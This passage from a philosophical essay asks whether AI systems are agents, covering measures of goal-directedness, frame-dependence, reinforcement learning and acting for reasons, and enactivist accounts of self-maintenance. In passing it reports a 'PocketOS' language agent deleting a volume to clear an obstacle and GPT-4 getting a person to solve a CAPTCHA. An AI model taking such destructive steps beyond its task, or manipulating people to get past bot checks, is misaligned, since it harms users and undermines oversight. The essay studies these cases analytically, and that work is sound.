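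Their point about how finely to describe a goal is better. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap the cheddar for mozzarella and see what happens, but can never rule out every alternative. The same is true of people. A woman who makes coffee every morning may not know whether she wants the taste, the caffeine or a few minutes away from her desk, but it would be odd to conclude that there is no fact about whether her trip to the kitchen is goal-directed. There may be no precise answer to what a system's goal is, even if there is a definite answer to whether it is pursuing a goal of roughly that kind.

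Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that real systems interact with other systems. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that runs the wrong way may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, since companies increasingly run many agents together, but an amount can be objective even if it takes too much computation to work out. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put systems in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence. The observer will still have to decide what the system is persisting in, which brings back the difficulty of describing goals.

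The argument that bears most directly on objectivity starts from Dennett's view that two intentional descriptions can be equally good. If so, a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Rajcic and Søgaard go too far when they add that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find it, since Orseau's test for agents didn't detect one in the triangle running in circles. But the scores do depend on a model, and the people who devised the measures accept much of this dependence.

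In 2025 David Abel and colleagues generalized this dependence in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. A frame is a set of choices about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals to consider, and what would count as adapting. *Discovering Agents* has examples of most of these choices. The thermostat is an agent if its designers are included. If the cheese is left out of the description of the mouse, the mouse's position looks like its goal. A common design in reinforcement learning has one component that chooses actions and another that estimates how good they are. Kenton's method finds two agents in a detailed description of this design and one in a coarser description. It can also count a human and a robot as a single agent if they share a goal.

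Agency, like speed, can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but observers who agree on a frame get the same speed. Likewise, observers who agree on the variables and the possible goals get the same MEG. However, physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. Two people who disagree about whether to include the thermostat's designers can therefore explain their disagreement but cannot combine their results. For many purposes, they can choose the frame that suits the practical question. Someone deciding whether to retrain a system should include the training process, while someone deciding whether to leave it unsupervised with a database overnight should not.

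### Testing how a system processes information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective instead of a property of the system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems that behave alike may work very differently. They propose to look at how a system transforms the information it receives, and they sort systems into three classes:

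- Class I systems have no memory. Their output is R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t), where I(t) is the input at time t, α(t) is a multiplier that doesn't depend on the input, and ε(t) is random noise. Apart from the noise, one could work out the input from the output.
- Class II systems can have memory, but their way of transforming the input is fixed. Their output is R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t), where T is the fixed transformation.
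- Class III systems change their own way of transforming inputs. Their output is R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, and the transformation is updated by T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t), where G is a rule that takes account of what the system has just done.

Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that all Class III systems are. Their simulated example of Class II is a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. For Class III, they add slow adjustments that change the memristor's sensitivity according to its recent activity. When they feed both an oscillating signal that gradually speeds up, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settles at a constant level, while the adaptive one becomes clearly more sensitive after 30 to 40 seconds. An observer who controls the inputs can therefore detect the difference from outside.

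Kagan and colleagues put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, though "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. An ordinary thermostat also doesn't fit their definition of Class I, because it switches on at both 15 and 17 degrees, so one can't work out the temperature from what it does. The thermostat in their simulation avoids this problem only because it switches between two settings on a timetable, whatever its input.

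More seriously, the line between Class II and Class III depends on how one describes the system, as Floridi and Sanders's criterion of adaptability did. The adaptive memristor belongs in Class II if we count its sensitivity as part of its internal state, because fixed equations govern that sensitivity. Floridi and Sanders accepted this dependence, but Kagan and colleagues can't accept it as easily because they wanted a test that doesn't depend on how the system is described.

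One possible reply is that some descriptions are more natural than others, for instance because sensitivity changes much more slowly than the rest of the memristor's state. That may be enough to choose a description for a circuit, but it helps less with a language agent that saves notes for itself. Such an agent is at most Class II if the notes count as input, but passes the test if they count as part of its rule.

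## Can a system trained by reward act for reasons?

The measures of goal-directedness mostly depend on what a system does now, or would do if its surroundings changed, and little on how it came to behave that way. Computer scientists routinely call a system that learns from reward an "agent", but not a spam filter. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) thinks this usage reflects a real difference in how the two kinds of system learn. He later argued that some systems that learn from reward also act for reasons.

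### Dretske on learning to act

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird pecks at all sorts of things, and red pellets turn out to taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. Dretske would count the pecking as an action because it meets three conditions:

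- The bird has an inner state that is correlated with something in its environment, in this case red pellets.
- The bird has learned to peck when it is in that state.
- The bird learned this partly because the state is correlated with red pellets.

Dretske needed the last condition because he wanted the content of a thought to make a difference to behaviour. If the same visual state had occurred with gravel instead of pellets, pecking would not have been rewarded and the bird would not have learned to peck. The state's connection with pellets therefore helps explain why it now causes pecking, and Dretske was willing to say that the bird "believes" there are red pellets in front of it.

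A thermostat also has a state that is correlated with cold and turns on the heating, but it didn't learn the connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, didn't learn its response either. Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution or a designer can set up the same connection. Butlin admits that it isn't satisfying to answer that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. He suggests that agents need some independence from the information that went into building them, but mostly he grants Dretske's claim that learning matters.

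His own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and the training program compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network. Eventually some pattern of activity in the network correlated with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, the network answered "panda" when the pattern occurred. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Having a function isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

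### Learning what an output leads to

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the system gets the correct answer after every attempt. Its answer about one picture had no effect on which picture came next. DQN, a program from about the same time that learned to play Atari games, was never given the correct move. It received the screen image, made a move and received the change in score, and its move helped determine what appeared on the screen next. A move that scores nothing may still be needed to reach a place where the player can score a lot.

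Reinforcement learning deals with this by aiming at cumulative reward, usually with a discount for delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later and as 8.1 when it comes two steps later.

DQN used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the cumulative reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

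R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action available there. Suppose that opening a door scores nothing but leads to a coin worth 10, while staying outside scores 1 and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, and the program corrects half of each error. The first time it goes through the door, it learns nothing about the door, but its estimate for taking the coin rises to 5. The second time, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. Opening the door now looks better than staying outside, although the program has never received a point for opening it.

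Butlin calls this "sensitivity to instrumental value" and defines agency by it. On his account, something is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that meets two conditions. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

| System | Agent? | Reason |
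|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its answers don't affect its later inputs |
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally not | Its choices don't change the situation it faces |
| Robot programmed with an efficient route through a maze | No | It hasn't learned the route |
| DQN | Yes | It learned to make moves for what they lead to |
| DQN after engineers have stopped its training | Yes | Its moves still result from that learning |
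| Network that learned to copy DQN's moves from examples | No | It only learned to match moves to screens |

Butlin's view that DQN still acts after training conflicts with the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, under which a trained Go network with fixed weights is not an agent by itself. For Butlin, an output is an action because of its causal history, and stopping the training doesn't change that history.

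The verdict on the copying network is harder to accept, because the network could make exactly the same moves as DQN. Butlin accepts that agency depends on the past in this way, and even that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Many people will find that incredible, particularly if the replica starts walking and talking straight away. Butlin replies that theories based only on what happens at the moment of action cannot easily distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. But the two also differ at that moment, because DQN outputs estimates of future score, while AlexNet outputs probabilities that a picture belongs in a category.

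Histories are also harder to trace in software than in animals. If an engineer copies DQN's weights to another computer, the copy presumably inherits DQN's history, because what earned points shaped those weights. A network that learned to imitate DQN also plays as it does because of what earned DQN points, though less directly. Butlin says that what earned DQN points explains only where the imitator's training examples came from. That difference is real, but relying on it makes agency depend on how engineers chose to transfer a skill.

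### Two ways to choose a lever

A system could be an agent in this sense without acting for reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search forward can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. His argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of control.

A model-free system, such as Q-learning, stores how good each action has been and picks the best, without representing what the action brings about. A model-based system learns what each action leads to and how good those results are, and it works out the value of an action when it has to choose. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of which situation follows each action and another of the reward in each situation. It then calculates the total reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first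 step of the best sequence.

Suppose a left lever gives food worth 10 and a right lever gives water worth 4. Both kinds of system learn to press left. Then an experimenter makes the food worthless and lets both systems learn this away from the levers.

| | What the system has stored | Stored after the food loses its value | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Left 10, right 4 | Left 10, right 4 | Left |
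| Model-based | Left gives food, right gives water; food 10, water 4 | Left gives food, right gives water; food 0, water 4 | Right |

The model-free system has not pressed the levers again, so its estimates of their value stay the same. If it corrects half of each error, it has to press left twice more, getting the worthless food both times, for its estimate to fall from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5, which is below the value of pressing right. The model-based system switches at once because it calculates with the food's new value.

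This difference matters for the standard theory of action. Davidson's primary reason pairs a pro attitude with a belief that the action is of the kind that attitude favors. The model-based system has a value for food and a separate representation that the left lever gives food, which together cause it to press. The model-free system has only the equivalent of Davidson's conclusion, that pressing left has something in its favor. It lacks the premises, so when they stop being true, it does not detect that the conclusion no longer follows.

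### The experiment with rats

The example follows an experiment that psychologists call outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then taught the rats an aversion to one of the foods by making them ill after they ate it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

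The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others, whether the two foods had come on separate days or had strictly alternated within each session. Because the lever delivered nothing during the test, the rats couldn't have learned from new presses that it now led to something nasty. The control group had been ill too, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson also used the foods to reward pressing again, and found that the aversions in the two groups were about equally strong.

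With model-free learning, both groups would have pressed equally often, so the rats must have stored some connection between the lever and the particular food. But the lever may have put them off by reminding them of the food, so the result doesn't show that they searched through possible futures. A later experiment by Bernard Balleine suggests that rats also have to learn the value of a food. He trained rats to press for a new food while they were full and tested them when they were hungry. Hunger made no detectable difference to their pressing unless they had already tasted the food while hungry.

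People often behave like the model-free system. Someone who has changed jobs may set off towards her old office one morning, though she has no wish to go there. Psychologists call such behaviour habitual rather than goal-directed. Some researchers hold that even a model-free system can have intentions, although intending something normally seems to involve planning and some idea of what causes what. They have a point, since a skilled driver brakes intentionally without working out what would happen if she didn't. But she can usually say what braking is for, and she would stop braking if she learned that the car ahead was only a reflection. Once the food loses its value, it's hard to say what the model-free system could be pressing left to get. Its earlier rewards explain why it presses left, but they don't give it an aim that it could find no longer worth pursuing.

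*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a more demanding condition for agency than Butlin did in 2022. It identifies agency with the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one did this or that. It takes this ability to explain what natural and artificial agents have in common. On this view, DQN would apparently not be an agent, but the woman driving to her old office would be, because she has the ability even when she isn't using it. Butlin can count both as agents and say that only the woman is capable of acting for reasons. His view seems preferable because it distinguishes DQN from AlexNet, whereas requiring counterfactual models for agency would group them together.

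### Whose reasons are they?

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, accepts most of this but denies that searching forward is enough for acting on a reason. Butlin describes only goal-directed control, which Dung treats as one part of a broader profile of agency. He thinks reasons must involve mental states that belong to the agent as a whole. For example, when you reach for a cup, your brain predicts the effects of various muscle commands and selects among them. You can't reflect on these calculations or become conscious of them, and it would be odd to call them your reasons for moving your elbow in a certain way.

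The example shows that a search somewhere inside a system doesn't automatically give the whole system a reason. But in his earlier paper, Butlin attributes goals to the whole system that interacts with an environment over an episode, and only functions to its parts. The search in the lever machine selects what the whole machine does based on what the whole machine is rewarded for, whereas the calculations for your elbow usually serve an aim that something else has set.

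Dung asks for more than this. He proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and then endorse or reject them are together sufficient for acting for reasons. He takes his account of belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. On their account, a system's information must be separate enough from its motivation to combine with different goals, and the system must be able to combine pieces of information with one another. The information must also have some internal structure, typically with parts that stand for objects or properties, and the system must revise it when it gets new evidence.

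R-Max stores information about the environment and about rewards in separate tables, so it satisfies part of this account. But each row of the environment table stands for a whole situation, with no parts that represent the lever or the food. So R-Max may lack beliefs even though it can search forward. Dung allows that some current or near-future model-based systems might meet the conditions. If he, Newen and Starzak are right about belief, Butlin has identified at most something similar to, but simpler than, the kind of reason Davidson had in mind.

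Reflection is less convincing as a general requirement. A three-year-old who pushes a chair to the kitchen counter to reach the biscuits is surely doing it for a reason, and she would leave the chair alone if she saw that the tin was empty. But she probably can't consider whether liking biscuits is a good reason. Dung leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways for a system to own its reasons, so his proposal doesn't exclude her, but it does rule out the argument that a system acts for reasons simply because it has a model and a search procedure.

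Part of the disagreement is about what "reasons" means. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses the word loosely, counting a system as acting for reasons if it behaves as if it had preferences that drive its choices. Butlin's condition is stricter. The system must represent the facts that favour an action, and those facts must help to select it. This condition captures something important about the child and the biscuits. It also gives a causal theorist most of what she wants, without requiring beliefs as rich as a person's.

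### Can a trained system be committed to anything?

A different worry is that training by reward produces only dispositions, however complicated, while people who act for reasons can also hold themselves to a standard. Someone committed to recycling sees throwing a bottle in the wrong bin as her own failure. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that reward can produce such commitments and that we can detect them without first finding any beliefs in the system.

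Fleig-Goldstein proposes to test for what he calls a meta-reflective capacity. A system has this capacity with respect to a goal if, when its limits change, it changes how it pursues the goal so that it still does as well as its limits allow. Suppose a chess program looks five moves ahead and uses the best rule of thumb for that depth. If an engineer lets it look fifty moves ahead, the old rule may no longer be the best, and a program with this capacity would replace it. He claims that the capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to the goal.

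The strength of a commitment depends on what makes it break down. One vegan eats meat either when very hungry or to avoid embarrassing a host, while another eats it only when very hungry. The second vegan is more committed because her exceptions are a proper subset of the first's. If one person gives in only to hunger and another only to embarrassment, the account doesn't rank them.

Fleig-Goldstein finds limited commitments of this kind in language models. If a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, the older model GPT-3 would often agree and apologise, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. When asked for a room with no elephant, many image generators drew one with an elephant, apologised when corrected, and then drew another elephant. He takes the arithmetic case to show a weak commitment to rational standards and the elephant case to show how narrow such commitments can be.

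The arithmetic example is weak evidence. GPT-4 may have learned that agreeing with wrong sums earns low ratings, which would be a better disposition than GPT-3's but still only a disposition. Fleig-Goldstein would answer that no single reply matters much, and that a commitment shows in how a system responds as the pressure increases. Yet he also accepts that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it went to the bread box when it ran out of bread, and ordered more online when the box was empty. Even a stream that flows around obstacles might have a commitment in a very weak sense.

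This is hard to reconcile with his own starting point, that a committed person is prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short. The toaster persists, but nothing suggests that it treats untoasted bread as its own failure. Fleig-Goldstein replies that recognising an error as an error requires the capacity he describes. That may be true, but it would make the capacity necessary for commitment, not sufficient. His test could still be useful for Dung's purposes, because a system that fails it, like the image generators, is unlikely to be revising its conduct in light of reasons, even when it apologises.

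### Where language models stand now

In 2022 Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. During this training, the model's guesses can't affect what comes next, because the text is already written. When people use the model, its words do become part of its input, but it has never learned to take advantage of this. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before choosing one, but he thought this isn't enough for agency either, because they don't choose a sentence for its effect on their later input.

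This argument no longer covers most of the models that people use for agents. Companies now also train them by reinforcement learning, often on tasks with many steps, such as finding a bug, changing the code and running the tests. Opening a file brings no reward by itself, but it changes what the model reads next, and an attempt is more likely to end in a reward if the model opens the right file. A model that learns from such attempts meets Butlin's conditions for agency. This holds even if the reward comes only at the end, because Butlin accepts methods that learn from the total reward after each choice and never represent which situation the choice leads to.

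A chatbot that has learned only from ratings of single replies is a harder case. If each word counts as an output, the early words set up the later ones, and the model can learn to choose them for that effect. If the whole reply is the output, the training is more like learning which slot machine pays best. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program, which suggests he would also treat the chatbot's whole replies as outputs, but his definition doesn't settle the question.

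Even a model with the right sort of training has also learned in other ways. Butlin thinks that systems become agents gradually, as the right sort of training comes to explain more of what they do, so some outputs of a language agent may be actions while others are not. The PocketOS agent may have learned by reinforcement that removing obstacles leads to finished tasks, in which case there is a good case, on his view, that the deletion was an action. Or it may have reproduced a step that engineers often take in its training text. Even the developer would find it hard to tell which, and harder still if the model had also learned to imitate records of other agents at work.

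Whether the agent acted for a reason depends on how it arrived at the command. Butlin pointed out that a language model's skill at prediction could help it foresee the consequences of its actions. The model would also have to evaluate those consequences and use the evaluation in choosing what to do. Many language agents now write what look like predictions and evaluations before they act, for example that deleting a certain volume will remove a mismatch. This writing is a forward search only if it helps determine what the agent does.

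An engineer could adapt the experiment with rats to find out. She would start many copies of a session in which deleting a volume would fix a login problem. In each copy, she would put a note in an unrelated file saying that the company is about to retire a login. Half the notes would refer to the broken login and half to a different one. If only the note about the broken login makes the agent less likely to delete the volume, its choice depends on the value of the result.

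That still wouldn't prove that the agent searched forward. A rat learns about the spoiled food only once, but a language model may have encountered thousands of tasks in which something was about to be retired, and it could have learned to leave such things alone. A model-free system can change its behavior at once if its input includes news about the outcome and it has learned how to respond to such news. The engineer would get better evidence by changing the agent's written prediction, just before it chooses, to one in which the deletion leaves the login problem unsolved. If the agent deletes the volume anyway, the prediction wasn't its reason.

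## Must an agent's goals be its own?

Many philosophers think that an agent must pursue goals of its own, and that no current AI system does. Even if an AI system's prediction was its reason for deleting a volume, the system was trying to fix the login only because a user had given it a task and a company had trained it to finish tasks.

A person's goal may be her own because nobody else gave it to her, because she could drop it if she came to think it worthless, or because she stands to lose something if she fails. Writers on AI don't always say which of these senses they mean, and whether a machine's goals count as its own can depend on which one they use.

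### Three conditions for minimal agency

The three conditions that Symons and Abumusab adapted for chatbots come from an account that starts from bacteria instead of people. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions of "agent" from robotics, AI and biology and found a common core, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They turned this into the conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, which they consider necessary and together sufficient for minimal agency, the least demanding kind.

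Individuality means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. If every system got its boundaries from an observer, the observer's own boundaries would have to come from another observer, and so on without end.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of the activity, which turned out to be hard to define. It can't just be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Statistics about what influences what don't always help either, since a person who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as one who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on the idea that an agent changes the terms on which it interacts with its environment:

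dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. The equations for dS/dt and dE/dt are symmetric between system and environment, but the equation for Δp breaks that symmetry because the system's own state can change some of those conditions, p, during a limited period T. For example, while a diver stands on a cliff, the rock holds her up. When she pushes off, her muscles change that condition and gravity pulls her down. If she slips, the same condition changes, but she isn't the one who changes it.

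Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by a norm it generates itself. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease starts in her own body, but it isn't an action because it doesn't succeed or fail at anything. A kitten's bodily need to stay warm provides a norm, but when its mother keeps it warm, the kitten isn't acting.

The table applies the conditions to a bacterium and three artificial systems.

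| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes, it makes and repairs its own membrane | Yes, it changes how it swims | Yes, it needs the sugar to go on existing |
| Thermostat | No, a factory built it and people decide what counts as part of it | Arguably yes, it switches the heater on and off | No, somebody set the dial |
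| Reinforcement learner | Only a boundary that its designers drew | Yes, within limits that its designers set | Only a reward that its designers chose |
| Language agent | No, its files and weights stay the same whether it does anything or not | Partly, it writes text that steers its later steps | No, its training and its users supply the goals |

If even a thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition, that condition doesn't exclude much. Whether a machine counts as an agent then depends mostly on the individuality and normativity conditions, and Barandiaran and colleagues explain both in terms of self-maintenance.

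### Why norms might come from self-maintenance

This account belongs to a tradition with two overlapping branches. Enactivists think that minds arise from the way living creatures actively engage with their surroundings. Organisational theorists explain biological functions by how an organism's parts keep one another going. Both groups ask how something can go wrong for a system without an observer to judge it. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, and a thermostat that keeps a bedroom at 35 degrees fails only by the standards of the people who use the room. Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that norms take the place of laws in agents.

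Bacteria seem to have norms of this kind. A bacterium's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals of the metabolism close enough together to react. Each process would run down without the other, so the bacterium lasts only as long as it keeps producing itself. Swimming towards sugar helps it to do that and swimming into poison doesn't, whether or not anyone is watching. In the formal definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and supports at least one other. It must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. A candle flame meets only part of this definition. Its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing different when the wax runs low, so it isn't an agent.

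Self-maintenance supplies a standard that doesn't depend on an observer. It's less clear that failing to meet this standard matters to a bacterium any more than going out matters to a flame. Some actions also work against staying alive, such as a hunger striker's deliberate refusal of food, which is clearly an action.

Enactivists can account for the hunger strike by allowing self-maintenance at levels above metabolism. On this view, a person is partly a network of habits that support one another and that she maintains by acting on them. These habits form an identity with its own norms, so the hunger striker may be maintaining herself as a member of a movement even as she harms her body. This answer is reasonable, but if an identity can generate norms that conflict with survival, it's no longer obvious that an agent has to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this and write that life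 is sufficient for agency but not necessary, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets their account as requiring metabolism.

Tom Froese and colleagues call self-maintenance of this sort constitutive autonomy, and they contrast it with behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system copes with its environment. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), points out that behavioural autonomy can mean either running without human intervention, as a washing machine does, or pursuing goals, and perhaps setting them, as conditions change. Engineers who call a car autonomous mean behavioural autonomy. A delivery robot could navigate an unfamiliar city and still lack constitutive autonomy, because its body would stay intact even if it never moved again.

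### Are language models the wrong kind of thing?

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems and concluded that they aren't agents. It's hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the input text, the network that processes it or the hardware that runs the network, but none of these produces or sustains itself, and people have to keep the whole system running. Nothing threatens ChatGPT if it gets an answer wrong, and its designers chose the measure of error used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros also take its failure to notice a mistake until somebody asks about it as a sign that it has no norms of its own.

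Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about asymmetry. A bare language model only reacts to prompts, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. A language agent has similar aids, and the text it produces changes what it will do later, so it isn't merely reacting to the user. But they call it an automaton, a machine that can carry out long operations unsupervised but can't define its own norms. They think its behaviour is structured like purposeful behaviour because it learned from texts written by people with purposes.

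The claim about mistakes is the weakest part of this argument. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that developers now build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, so these models check their work without being asked. Their claim that nothing is at stake for the model is much stronger, because it could hold even if the model outperformed every human at every task.

The enactivists' answer about habits might seem to imply that language agents count as agents after all. An agent that keeps notes on how it likes to work, follows them, and rewrites them in light of the results would have something like habits. A defender of the account can object that real habits fade without practice, whereas a file stays as it is until somebody deletes it. But an engineer could easily remove that difference by having the computer delete any note that the agent hasn't used for a month. The notes would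 then depend on the agent's activity, and its activity on the notes. It would be very surprising if this turned something that wasn't an agent into one. An enactivist may reply that the engineer imposed the risk of deletion from outside, while a person's habits fade because of what her body is like. That sounds right, but it means that the origin of the risk matters as well as the risk itself.

In 2024, the biologist Johannes Jaeger defended a more sweeping version of the sceptical view. He argued that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm gets both its target and its computing environment from someone else. He also argued that software is largely independent of its hardware, a separation with no counterpart in living cells, and that algorithms deal with well-defined problems while organisms mostly face ill-defined ones. The last contrast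 is less clear for language agents, which often have to work out what users want from vague instructions. Jaeger could reply that training had already turned the agent's problem into one with a numerical target.

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), sees a general risk in accounts of this sort. Their defenders study how systems that everyone counts as agents work inside, then look for the same architecture elsewhere. Wong calls this chauvinism unless there is some reason to think that no other architecture could support agency. Enactivists give such a reason when they argue that a system that doesn't maintain itself has no norms of its own. The charge of chauvinism therefore doesn't refute them, but their reply depends on whether an agent's norms have to be its own.

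### Popa on human goals

Popa agrees that AI systems don't have goals of their own, but thinks that some of them could be agents anyway. She calls human goals "constitutive" of AI agency, meaning that they are part of what it is for an AI system to act. Her argument runs roughly like this:

- An AI system that merely runs without intervention isn't an agent. It also has to pursue goals, adapting to conditions that nobody described to it in advance.
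- People set those goals when they design the system. It may set further goals for itself, but only as sub-goals that serve what people built it to do.
- So an account of what the system does as an agent has to mention human goals.

Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody had listed, and when the information is ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user accordingly. Popa argues that the program's workings alone can't explain this caution, which makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. In another version, the program decides after many conversations that the user is better and recommends no further action, but the user then falls ill again. Popa counts this as a failure at the task of monitoring, and because people set that task, she thinks responsibility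 stays with people.

The example supports her claim about failure better than her claim about explanation. If the developers had trained the program with a heavier penalty for missing a crisis than for raising a false alarm, that would explain its caution without reference to what they hoped to achieve. Their hopes would explain why they chose those penalties, but what causes a system to have a goal needn't be part of the goal. Calling the premature all-clear a mistake, however, requires a standard, and the designers' aim of protecting users is the obvious one.

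Popa says she adopts Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, but she uses their preliminary wording, on which an agent acts according to "a certain goal or norm". Their full account requires the system to generate the norm itself. So an AI system whose goals are all set by people can still be an agent for Popa, though a dependent one, but not for Barandiaran and colleagues.

They would also disagree about artificial organisms. Suppose scientists built cells that fed, repaired themselves and reproduced. Popa would still explain the cells' reproduction by the goals of the research project, since the scientists may have chosen it as a cheaper way to get new cells than building every generation from scratch. On the other account, such a cell would be as much an agent as any bacterium, because it would keep itself going, whatever its makers wanted it for.

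The second view is more convincing here. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, but a collie that gets out and herds the neighbour's ducks is doing what it wants. Popa could say that a dog, unlike a program, also has biological goals such as survival. But herding isn't one of these, and it still seems to be the dog's own goal.

### Who set our goals?

Speakers at a symposium in Montreal in May 2026 returned several times to the question of where goals come from. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University said that agency in the philosophical sense has three dimensions: interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness. (Floridi and Sanders have a similar list, but their "autonomy" requires much less than self-directedness.) He granted that AI agents interact and adapt, but said they pursue goals that others assign them. He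 therefore didn't think sophisticated behaviour could settle whether they are agents in this sense. One of his examples was GPT-4 getting a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for keeping bots out.

Clémence Bergerot of Humboldt University applied a version of Barandiaran's conditions to reinforcement learning. She found rudimentary forms of all three, since the learner is distinct from its environment, influences it, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Yet designers specify the reward, draw the boundary and limit what the learner can do. Bergerot also considered "empowerment", a measure of how much control a system has over its environment. A system with more empowerment meets the asymmetry condition more fully, but the measure leaves out what the control is for. She concluded that current systems have agency only in a limited sense. Barandiaran was more sceptical and suggested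 that current AI may be intelligence without agency, the reverse of Floridi's slogan.

Jeff Sebo of New York University warned the symposium against applying stricter standards to AI than to humans, who are also products of biology, socialisation and other outside influences. Nobody chooses to get hungry or to care what other people think. A girl whose parents raise her to take over the family bakery may never want to do anything else, but she is still acting when she gets up at four to bake bread.

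Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, partly because these systems work within objectives that people fixed in advance. Later they compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, since in both cases others imposed the values, and they add that AI systems can't critically revise theirs. This comparison supports Sebo's view more than their own, because people who grew up under oppression are agents. A woman whose upbringing taught her never to contradict her husband still acts when she keeps quiet, even if she is less autonomous than she might have been.

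Formosa and colleagues use the comparison only to deny that AI has full autonomy, and it supports that conclusion well. It doesn't support their claim about basic agency, because their own example of a basic agent, a bacterium, can't revise its aims either.

Someone could reply to Sebo that evolution is blind, so hunger isn't really anyone else's goal, whereas a company does have plans for its product. That difference is real, but parents have plans for their children too, and a goal doesn't stop being the baker's because her mother had it first. The reply also makes agency depend too much on whether someone planned the goal. If two identical programs behaved the same way, but one came from deliberate design and the other from an unnoticed bug, it would be odd if only the second could act.

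Enactivists have a better reply, because they don't need to claim that nobody gave humans their goals. They can say that the baker and the bacterium have something to lose and the program doesn't, wherever their goals came from. So Sebo's warning works against Cossette-Lefebvre's version of the objection but not against the enactivist one.

### Aims that nobody specified

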